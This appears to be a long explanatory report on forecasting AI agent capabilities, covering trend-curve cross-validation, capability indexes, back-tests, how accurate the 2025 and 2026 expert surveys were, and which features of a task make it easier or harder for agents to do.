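Epoch compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. For its capability index, it first fitted each curve only to models released by June 2024, then scored the curve's predictions against models released in the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It then added one more model to the fitting data, repeated the process, and continued until the data ran out. The score is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. This gives large misses more weight than an ordinary average does.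 For example, misses of one point and seven points give an error of five, while their ordinary average is four.

This procedure tests each curve as a forecast, by fitting it to earlier data and checking it against later data. Choosing the curve that best fits the whole record would favour flexible curves, which can follow accidents in the data and then go badly wrong beyond them. Leaving out models at random wouldn't be a fair test either, because a curve could be fitted to models from 2026 and then tested on models from 2025. Epoch also chose six months as its main lead time before comparing the results, so it couldn't pick a lead time to favour a particular curve.

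The reasoning split predicted best overall on the capability index, the time horizons and the maths index. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast, so their time horizons doubled in a third to a half of the time. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate. Its conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, including using only the companies' main numbered releases and filling in daily values so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

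WeirdML was the only measure that showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models in this test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. Another possible explanation is that the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and maths, where a program can check the answers, so they can't show whether progress sped up in other kinds of work.

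The test has two weaknesses as a simulation of forecasting. First, the period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains fewer than four non-overlapping six-month periods, so the many windows mostly cover the same events. Second, the winning curve benefited from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI didn't release o1, the first prominent one, until that September. Cross-validation keeps later results out of the fit, but the person who decides which curves to try still knows them.

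Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that, because capability has no natural unit, a trend line may bend because of the scale rather than the models. The scale is a less likely explanation when three measures built in different ways all bend, although they all rely on programming and maths and so are not fully independent. A bend caused by the scale also makes a forecast wrong only if the line bends differently over the forecast period than it did over the period before.

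### A one-time push or a lasting change?

Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to reuse the approaches that worked. If this training caused the acceleration, a forecaster needs to know whether it can keep speeding up progress.

The argument for a one-time push is that companies could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their computing budgets, but once it takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computation that goes into training a model, a company can do ten times as much of it and raise the total by only 9%. At a share of 10%, the same tenfold increase nearly doubles the total. At 50%, it makes the total five and a half times as large. On this view, agents keep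 the abilities they have gained, but the doubling time drifts back towards seven months.

Even if the doubling time returned to seven months immediately, the error in a short forecast would be limited. Starting from 43 hours, the horizon would reach 78 hours in six months instead of 140, and 140 hours in twelve months instead of 430. A forecaster who wrongly assumed that the fast pace would continue would therefore overestimate the horizon by a factor of less than two after six months and about three after twelve.

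The evidence on how reinforcement learning affected the rate of progress is mixed. In early 2025 Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought there were reasonably good arguments that scaling it up would bring very fast progress, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. By August he judged that progress had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, without a very large jump. Epoch's reasoning split looks more like a lasting change, since it has a steeper slope as well as a higher starting level. But a push that lasts two or three years also produces a steeper slope until it ends, and fitting a curve before the push ends can't distinguish the two.

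It isn't certain that reinforcement learning caused the faster trend. Epoch AI points out that companies started using more reinforcement learning, more computation while models answer, and long written reasoning within the same few months. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch dates the faster trend to early 2024, before o1 was released.

Todd was writing in spring 2026 about a possible second acceleration. On Anthropic's own version of the capability index, the company's new model Mythos had made about six months of progress in two. He lists four explanations:

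- It could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with competitors it had trailed.
- Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of computation, which it can't keep increasing at that rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.
- Models could be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, that carry over from tasks of weeks to tasks of months.
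- AI could be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

He found the first two most plausible, but neither is a reason to change the doubling time. The comparison with competitors also shows how evidence from one company's models can mislead, since a company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier does. Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch's index, which compares models from many companies.

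By November the fourth explanation had more support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI.) METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

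If that is right, the cause of the faster pace could strengthen as models improve, unlike a budget share, which eventually reaches a limit. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) also attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier without any increase in research effort. Both causes may be at work, in unknown proportions.

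METR's assessment is mainly a reason to take the fast end of the interval seriously when extrapolating. If a doubling time of 4.3 months describes the earlier period, and growth in time horizons has sped up as much as METR estimates for capabilities in general, the doubling time would now be about 2.2 months. A line fitted to several years of models would take a while to reflect the change, because most of its points come from the slower period.

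### Benchmarks with a ceiling

Time horizons have no obvious upper limit, but a test score can't go above 100%. A straight line through rising scores eventually predicts the impossible, so forecasters use an S-curve instead:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ax + b)))

Here *x* is the release date or some measure of capability, *a* sets how steep the curve is, and *b* shifts it left or right. METR's method uses the same kind of logistic curve, except that this one rises. Equal increases in *x* multiply the odds of success by the same factor.

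Suppose the best agents solved 20% of a benchmark's tasks a year ago and solve 50% now. Their odds of success quadrupled, from 1:4 to 1:1. At the same pace, the odds will be 4:1 in a year, a score of 80%, and 16:1 the year after, or 94%. A straight line would also give 80% next year, but 110% the year after. The choice between the two methods matters little except near the top or bottom of the range. Scores on a benchmark that agents have barely begun to solve can stay low for some time and then rise quickly. If the odds quadruple every year, a score of 2% becomes 8% after one year, 25% after two and 57% after three.

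To fit an S-curve, the forecaster has to supply its ceiling. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses 100% for most tests, but 1.67 for RE-Bench, where a score of 1 marks the level of a human expert and agents can score higher. The method doesn't work when nobody knows the ceiling. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to time horizons because their growth has shown no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Small differences in the data would then produce very different estimates of where growth will stop.

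### Using an index to predict a score

A new benchmark may have scores for only a handful of models, too few to show a trend. A capability index helps because it covers a longer period by combining many benchmarks. Epoch's index combines 37, according to Todd.

Such indexes usually come from item-response theory, the statistical method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to time horizons. The version that Epoch AI used for its maths index gives each model an ability *θ*, and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which says how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

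chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% on a question with a discrimination of 1, and 88% on one with a discrimination of 2. A computer searches for the ability, difficulty and discrimination values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Models that have taken both old and new tests link the two, so the index can continue after its older tests are saturated. The units are arbitrary. To make its maths index comparable with the main index, Epoch scaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

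To forecast with an index, the forecaster first extends the index in time and then converts the future value into a benchmark score. If GPT-5 stood at about 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 thirteen months later, the frontier rose by about 1.2 points a month. Suppose that models at 150 solve 10% of a new benchmark and models at 158 solve 25%. Those eight points triple the odds of success, from 1:9 to 1:3. The S-curve triples the odds again with every further eight points, so it gives 50% for a model at 166 and 75% for one at 174. At 1.2 points a month, the index would reach 174 six or seven months after Astra. The benchmark can be only a few weeks old, because the trend over time comes from the index.

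The second step assumes that one number describes a model well enough. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a counterexample. Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. But Astra scored 170 on maths benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone who predicted a coding test from the overall index would have put the two models in the wrong order. At 1.2 points a month, the gap between Astra's maths and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress, so a separate index for each field can noticeably improve a six-month forecast.

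An index can also be used to estimate a measurement that doesn't exist yet. Todd used the correlation between Anthropic's index and METR's horizons to predict that Mythos would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of around six hours. At the time, METR's suite couldn't reliably measure a horizon as long as 40 hours. People tend to make estimates like this in the days after a release, when the only scores available are often the ones the company chose to publish, which are likely to make the model look better than it is.

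### How well do these methods do in back-tests?

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting a model's benchmark score. Each starts from either the model's release date or the computation used to train it, and either predicts the score directly or first predicts one of two measures of general capability. The first measure, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The second is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

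Pimpale and colleagues used 38 language models and six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning. They sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Epoch later used a similar procedure. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, and an error of 0.10 means ten percentage points.

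| Route to the score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best forecasting method missed by about eight percentage points, and the next best by nine or ten. These errors are large when scores are close to 100%. If the forecast is 87% and the actual score is nine or ten points lower, the agent fails nearly twice as many tasks as forecast.

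A model's release date predicts its abilities better than computation does, partly because a later date reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. The date is also always public, while companies have mostly stopped disclosing how much computation they use. The available computation figures cover only the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering, which grew fastest with reasoning models.

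A separate back-test covered only the conversion step, for models whose capability is already known. The typical error was 0.068 with PC-1, 0.080 with Elo, 0.102 with computation and 0.146 with the release date. PC-1 was calculated without the benchmark being predicted. Scores on other benchmarks therefore predict an existing model's missing score well, and far better than its release date does.

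Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks. They used the date to predict Elo ratings and the ratings to predict scores, because nearly all the best models had Elo ratings. Scores also depend on how much effort goes into the scaffold. With the researchers' own simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing test whose problems people have checked. With the best public scaffold, the same model solved 62%. In February 2025, they therefore made two forecasts for January 2026: 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. The gap was smaller because fewer people had tried to improve the scaffolds. For RE-Bench, they forecast a score of 0.73.

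The paper also forecast that agents with the best scaffolds would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. It forecast that they would match the human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, but that interval was wider, from August 2025 to May 2033, because METR had supplied scores for only eight models. All the intervals extended further after the central date than before it, although the paper warned that reasoning models might make progress faster than it forecast.

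The back-tests only partly support these forecasts. The agent forecasts looked eleven months ahead, but some of the test periods were as short as two months, and most of the models predated reasoning models. Epoch's April 2026 study partly addresses these limits, with lead times of up to a year and many reasoning models, but it tests only the first step, which is forecasting the trend in an index or a horizon. The evidence for converting an index to an agent's score on a particular benchmark still comes mainly from the older, shorter test.

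## How accurate have one-year forecasts been?

Forecasts recorded in advance cannot benefit from hindsight, as back-tests can. AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, and the AI Futures Project collect such forecasts in their yearly survey. Around New Year 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year, and Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results.

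AI Digest found most of the respondents through X and its monthly newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of AI researchers. While 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Most of the group's median forecasts for benchmarks were fairly close, though people with these views might be expected to overestimate progress.

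| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

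The median forecast was more accurate than a prediction of no change on every benchmark, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified. The median respondent predicted 96% of the year's actual gain on FrontierMath, 94% on RE-Bench, 74% on OSWorld and 57% on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected a gain of 16 points, but the actual gain was 9.

The last column covers respondents who also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. Over the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges did, so they were well calibrated on average. But only about four in ten respondents gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

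### Some of the accuracy was luck

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost exact because it combines forecasts from two groups with opposite errors. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median after it was about 10% too high. OpenAI measured the 24% itself. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the result, never measured o3 above 18.7%.

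The other results are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. OSWorld's designers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. Epoch later revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from about six percentage points to 13.

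### Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the miss on Cybench, based on explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some respondents stressed how hard the benchmark was and didn't extend the trend in its scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at hacking invites scrutiny.

Ignoring the trend can explain only a little of the survey's error. Pimpale and colleagues extended the trend and forecast 66%, which was four points above the survey's median and 16 below the result. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was almost as close as the survey's, and the survey was much more accurate on RE-Bench. In this small comparison, the survey did at least as well as a statistical model.

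Cybench also has only 39 tasks, so a miss of 20 percentage points is about eight tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 got the winning score by solving 32 of the 39, according to Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's blog.

On SWE-bench Verified, respondents had sensible reasons to expect a higher score. The tasks suit reasoning models, companies work hard to do well on this benchmark, and scores in the middle of an S-curve tend to rise quickly. Many forecasts were therefore close to 90%, where respondents thought the benchmark would saturate. Epoch is puzzled that the result was so much lower, since it estimates that only 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty. But all the models Epoch has tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to exceed their combined total to reach the median forecast of 88%.

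A few respondents forecast a RE-Bench score above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its problems.

### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The survey also covered AI's effects outside benchmarks. Four questions were about the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. Respondents gave the probability that each level would rise during 2025.

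| Area of risk | Change in level | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | none, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The three questions with a result have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of 0.26. The median forecasts therefore did slightly worse than answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25, although three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill. The least accurate forecast was about chemical and biological weapons. Many respondents argued that models wouldn't devise truly new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was right. But a model could also reach OpenAI's high level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and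 GPT-5.2 seems to have reached it that way. These were partly forecasts of OpenAI's decisions, since the company sets the levels and can rewrite the framework.

The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (their December revenue times 12). The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents gave an 80% range that included the result.

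The forecast was too low partly because its starting value was out of date. The survey gave a figure of $4.7 billion, but its number for OpenAI came from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. Revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8. The old starting value and the low growth rate each made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.4, and together they made it too low by a factor of 1.9.

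Even Cotra, who came third in the whole survey, missed this, with a revenue forecast of about $17 billion. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which was close to $17 billion. Then she realised she had multiplied the survey's starting value by the growth she expected, so the misreading probably made no difference.

Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected the share of Americans who named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to 0.6%. Epoch suspects that many respondents picked a small round number.

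### Expectations for advanced AI made little difference

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but were no more accurate. The first group averaged −0.01 and the second 0.06 on the survey's accuracy scale, where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

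Forecasters who expected human-level AI later predicted benchmark scores as well as those who expected it sooner. This weakens an inference that the AI Futures Project draws while cautioning that it is naive. The project infers that AI is roughly on course to reach human level in 2030, because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and their median date was 2030. But two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how well those scores measure AI's ability to replace human workers.

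Three of the project's own staff who shared their names ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the survey. They did particularly well on Cybench and public concern. Their worst forecasts were overestimates, one of SWE-bench Verified scores and two of RE-Bench scores.

### The time horizon in 2026

The 2026 survey closed on January 25, but it can't be fully scored until the year ends. Until then, the most informative forecast is probably Cotra's from January, which gave a median of 24 hours for the 50% time horizon.

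By March, Cotra considered her earlier forecast much too low because of Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and its results on the longest tasks. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours, if it could be measured.

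Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect a sharp rise. A bug that takes an hour to fix is hard to divide among several people, but a year-long project usually consists of many smaller jobs. Once agents can do 80-hour tasks reliably, a manager agent might be able to divide a project of almost any size among other agents. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a project cleanly is difficult. Splitting six months of work into parts that people could do without seeing the whole might take two months.

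We can test a plain extension of the trend by starting from Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025 with a horizon of 4.8 hours on METR's first suite. A twelve-month forecast from that point ends almost exactly at METR's update of November 20, 2026. Kinniment and colleagues imply a horizon of about 43 hours at that date. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 56 hours at the end of December.

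| Forecast | For | Hours | METR's November trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | late November 2026 | 16 | 43 |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | late November 2026 | 33 | 43 |
| Cotra's median in January | end of December 2026 | 24 | 56 |
| Cotra's guess in March | end of December 2026 | over 100 | 56 |

The forecast that assumed a seven-month doubling time was too low by a factor of 2.7, while the one that assumed 4.3 months was too low by a factor of 1.3. A forecaster in January could reasonably have used either, because that month METR published the faster estimate, based on recent progress, but still gave seven months for the whole period since 2019.

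Cotra's January forecast now looks too low by a factor of about 2.3, and her March guess too high by a factor of about 1.8 or more. She seems to have overcorrected after a single impressive model in February, much as the FrontierMath forecasters had after o3. Her January forecast was for the longest horizon METR would report by December 31. If METR publishes nothing more this year, the result will be close to 43 hours, just above her 80th percentile of 40.

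These comparisons would be firmer if METR had used the same tasks throughout. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite from January as nearly saturated, and the November figure comes from a new suite. Going from 4.8 to 43 hours in a year means a doubling every 3.8 months. If Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of 9.6 hours on the new tasks, the doubling time would be 5.6 months, and if it would have had 2.4 hours, 2.9 months. A factor of two is an ordinary uncertainty when the tasks change, so the November figure can't settle exactly how wrong each forecast was. The seven-month forecast is still hard to defend, because 43 hours would have to be too high by a factor of 2.7 for it to be right.

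Planned Obsolescence also has a January forecast for Epoch's capability index, and that forecast has been more accurate so far. The best score at the time was 154 and had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra simply extended that pace, unlike in the time horizon forecast, and predicted 169 for the end of December. A straight line between the two scores gives about 164 for mid-September, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 that month.

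Her median revenue forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. This time she started from the right figure, and her median implies growth of 3.6 times, somewhat less than in 2025. She also listed tasks that she expected agents to manage by December, such as organising a child's birthday party.

### A panel of experts and superforecasters

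Most people in the AI Digest survey followed AI closely and expected a lot from it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a broader group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) and members of the public.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

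The experts' forecast amounts to a little over one doubling in eight and a half months, or one every seven months. METR had by then published its estimate of one doubling every 4.3 months, which would have given 5.8 hours. Asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, the median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Even with a doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by September 2027, so the experts seem to have expected progress to slow well below its old pace.

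The starting value was also out of date. It was the longest horizon METR had published, but METR doesn't test every model and at the time had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so Mythos Preview must have existed while many panellists were still answering. Still, the speed at which measured horizons approached the panel's forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's suite was by then running out of tasks long enough for such models.

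A forecast for a programming benchmark went wrong even faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. The institute notes that its experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on the older benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

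A commenter on the post pointed out that the score of 33% was five problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. With only 15 problems, a model that solves five could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, a range that only just includes the experts' 14%.

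The comment doesn't make the forecast right, because the question was about the best score that any model would get. But it suggests one reason why people guess too low on such questions. When many models take a short test, one of them is likely to get lucky and set the record. Forecasters leave out this luck if they think only about how good a typical leading model will be.

### What the errors have in common

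The clearest fault these forecasts share is an out-of-date starting point. Revenue forecasters worked from an August figure. Some people who forecast SWE-bench Verified started from a score of 55% when o3 had already reached 72%, because AI Digest updated its reference numbers several weeks after the survey began. The panel worked from a record that was about to double. When a quantity triples or quadruples in a year, starting from a figure that is a few months old can cause as much error as a bad guess about the future.

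Using an out-of-date growth rate causes a similar error. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.8-fold. The panel's experts assumed a doubling time of seven months, although the pace had been faster for some time. If progress has also sped up since October 2025, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, someone who extended the trend correctly in January 2026 could still have made a forecast that was too low.

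Some forecasts were too high, however. Respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern, and Cotra was too high on every benchmark for 2025 except FrontierMath. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour time horizon plausible by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours.

In the AI Digest survey, results were above the median forecast on five of the seven numerical questions and below it on two. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, a split at least this uneven would happen 45% of the time. That calculation assumes the questions are independent, but they aren't, because one strong new model can raise scores on all five benchmarks and also increase revenue. The seven questions may be only about as informative as two or three independent ones, and they all cover a single year.

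The forecasts for 2026 include three more underestimates, but these probably have the same cause, since two are about METR's time horizon and the third is about programming. Different people made them, so it is hard to separate forecasting skill from the difficulty of the questions.

Loosely worded predictions provide even less evidence of accuracy. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, had forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. It counted this as a hit because Kimi K3 took first place on a web development ranking in July 2026, although it notes that the model did not lead overall. If the prediction had specified the best model overall, it could have been graded a miss.

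Underestimates also become visible sooner than overestimates when the forecast is about a record score, because a record can rise during the year but can't fall. A forecast that is too low can be proven wrong as early as January, as effectively happened with the one for LiveCodeBench Pro, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. In early December 2026, most of the year's underestimates are therefore known, but a forecast of a 300-hour horizon by December 31 can't yet be counted as wrong.

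## Which kinds of task become agent-executable first?

The trend in time horizons predicts how agents will do on typical tasks of a given length in METR's suite. Someone who wants to automate a particular job also needs to know whether it is easier or harder for agents than those tasks, and the difference can be very large. Redwood Research's essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (March 2026) looks at software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It estimates that agents' 50% time horizon on them is about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. The researcher who wrote it had expected a factor of four, and thought that well over 100 was plausible.

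With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 20 corresponds to almost 16 months of progress. The kind of task can therefore matter more than the lead time in a forecast six to twelve months ahead.

### Automatic checking

A task is verifiable if a program can check the result quickly and with little compute. Reinforcement learning relies on such checks during training. After training, an agent can also use them to solve new problems by testing its own output, seeing what failed and trying again.

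Redwood Research thinks that most of the advantage comes from agents being able to check their own work. Performance seems to drop a lot from tasks that agents can check themselves to tasks that only the AI company can check during training, and much less from those to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

Self-checking is valuable because small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent then succeeds 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). If tests let it find and repair nine out of ten mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the agent succeeds 82% of the time.

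In a Hacker News discussion of METR's results, the programmer Simon Willison said he used an agent to rewrite a web-page-parsing library in another programming language. The agent had 9,200 existing tests to pass and worked for more than four hours. Willison described this as solving a difficult problem by brute force.

The Redwood researcher gave agents two much larger software projects that would take people three to 30 years, and the agents completed what looked like three to 12 months' worth of work. One of the resulting programs matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features.

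He also used the same set-up for an AI research task whose results were easy to check. There the agents made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. They had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, so they spent most of their time on small adjustments. Part of the difference is that others had already optimised the starting point, which left less to gain. But the comparison suggests that automatic checks help most when an agent can reach the goal through many small improvements.

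By the strict definition, even the large software projects were not agent-executable. The researcher had to remind the agents which measurements mattered, tell them to keep going when they stopped too early, and ask them to tidy their code. Code quality was low because agents correct only the faults their tests reveal.

### Length and independent parts

Longer tasks are harder mainly because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake that nobody corrects. Length matters less if agents can find and fix their own mistakes. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks would be years or even decades, while the 90% horizon would still be hours or days.

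METR's formula shows how unusual that combination is. A 50% horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) and a 90% horizon of one working day (eight hours) imply a *β* of 0.4, which means that making a task ten times longer divides the odds of success by only 2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 has a *β* of 0.6 on METR's suite, so the same increase divides its odds by four. When *β* is as low as 0.4, an agent might fail a short task and complete a very long one, so length is a poor predictor of which jobs it can do.

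Task length is also a poor guide between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch. A forecaster ranking a five-minute task against a 25-minute task should look at their other features first.

A job that splits into independent parts, like METR's thousand one-hour maths problems, is easier than its total length suggests, because many copies of an agent can work on it in parallel. But the agent still needs a way to find the failures. If a 1,000-hour job consists of 500 two-hour parts and the agent succeeds at 80% of them, 100 parts will be wrong. The agent can find and redo those 100 if each part has a test; otherwise, a person might have to check all 500.

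Cotra reports a colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs may be a better indication of a task's difficulty than the time one person needs alone. The two have been similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours, which covers most of METR's earlier suite, but they can be very different for longer tasks. Fifty people might finish a 2,000-hour software port in a week, but they couldn't finish a 2,000-hour investigation that quickly if each finding determines where to look next.

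Even within software, some programs are easier to split into parts than others. Redwood Research considers programs made up of many small, separate features well suited to agents. Programs that depend on clever algorithms are harder. So are systems that run many processes at once, because a change in one place can cause a fault elsewhere.

### Instructions, context and other people

When instructions are incomplete, an agent has to guess what the person wants. If it guesses wrong, it may write tests based on the same guess, and its work will pass them.

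In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The stronger model did better on the longest tasks but still had trouble deciding what a good result would be.

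People can often supply the guidance an agent lacks. The Redwood researcher spent one to two hours writing guidance on goals, measurements and tools, then reused much of it for other projects. A company may therefore be able to make a job agent-executable by writing down its requirements, without waiting for a better model.

Local context is harder to write down, because much of it is in old conversations or experienced employees' memories. Training on public data can't teach a model why a particular firm pays one supplier early. METR leaves such context out of its tests, since the people it times are newcomers, like the models.

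Work that involves other people is also harder because people answer late, change their minds and disagree with one another. A model can't practise on the same real customer a thousand times, as it can on a programming problem, and an agent can't take back a badly judged email.

Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, which fits all these explanations. That finding doesn't show how much each feature contributes, because missing instructions, slow feedback and the need to work with other people tend to occur together. METR's tasks are also a weak test of how working with others affects agents, since agents work on them alone.

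### Slow feedback and costly attempts

An agent learns less from trial and error when it has to wait a long time for each result. A one-minute test suite can give it 480 results in eight hours, while a four-hour experiment gives it two. In Redwood Research's AI research task, the agents wasted a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

Slow feedback also makes training harder. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, which can take a long time to prove good or bad. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that the difficulty is a matter of degree. He argues that the usual training methods still work on such tasks but take longer, and that some of what models learn from verifiable tasks carries over to them.

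Expensive attempts cause a similar problem. If one attempt at a task uses $100,000 of computation, a company can't afford to let a model practise it thousands of times. The model has to learn how to spend a large budget by practising on cheaper tasks, and it may not learn this well. The Redwood researcher found Claude Opus 4.5 too reluctant to use resources and Opus 4.6 too wasteful. In March he thought AI was at least several years away from using expensive resources more efficiently than the best human experts.

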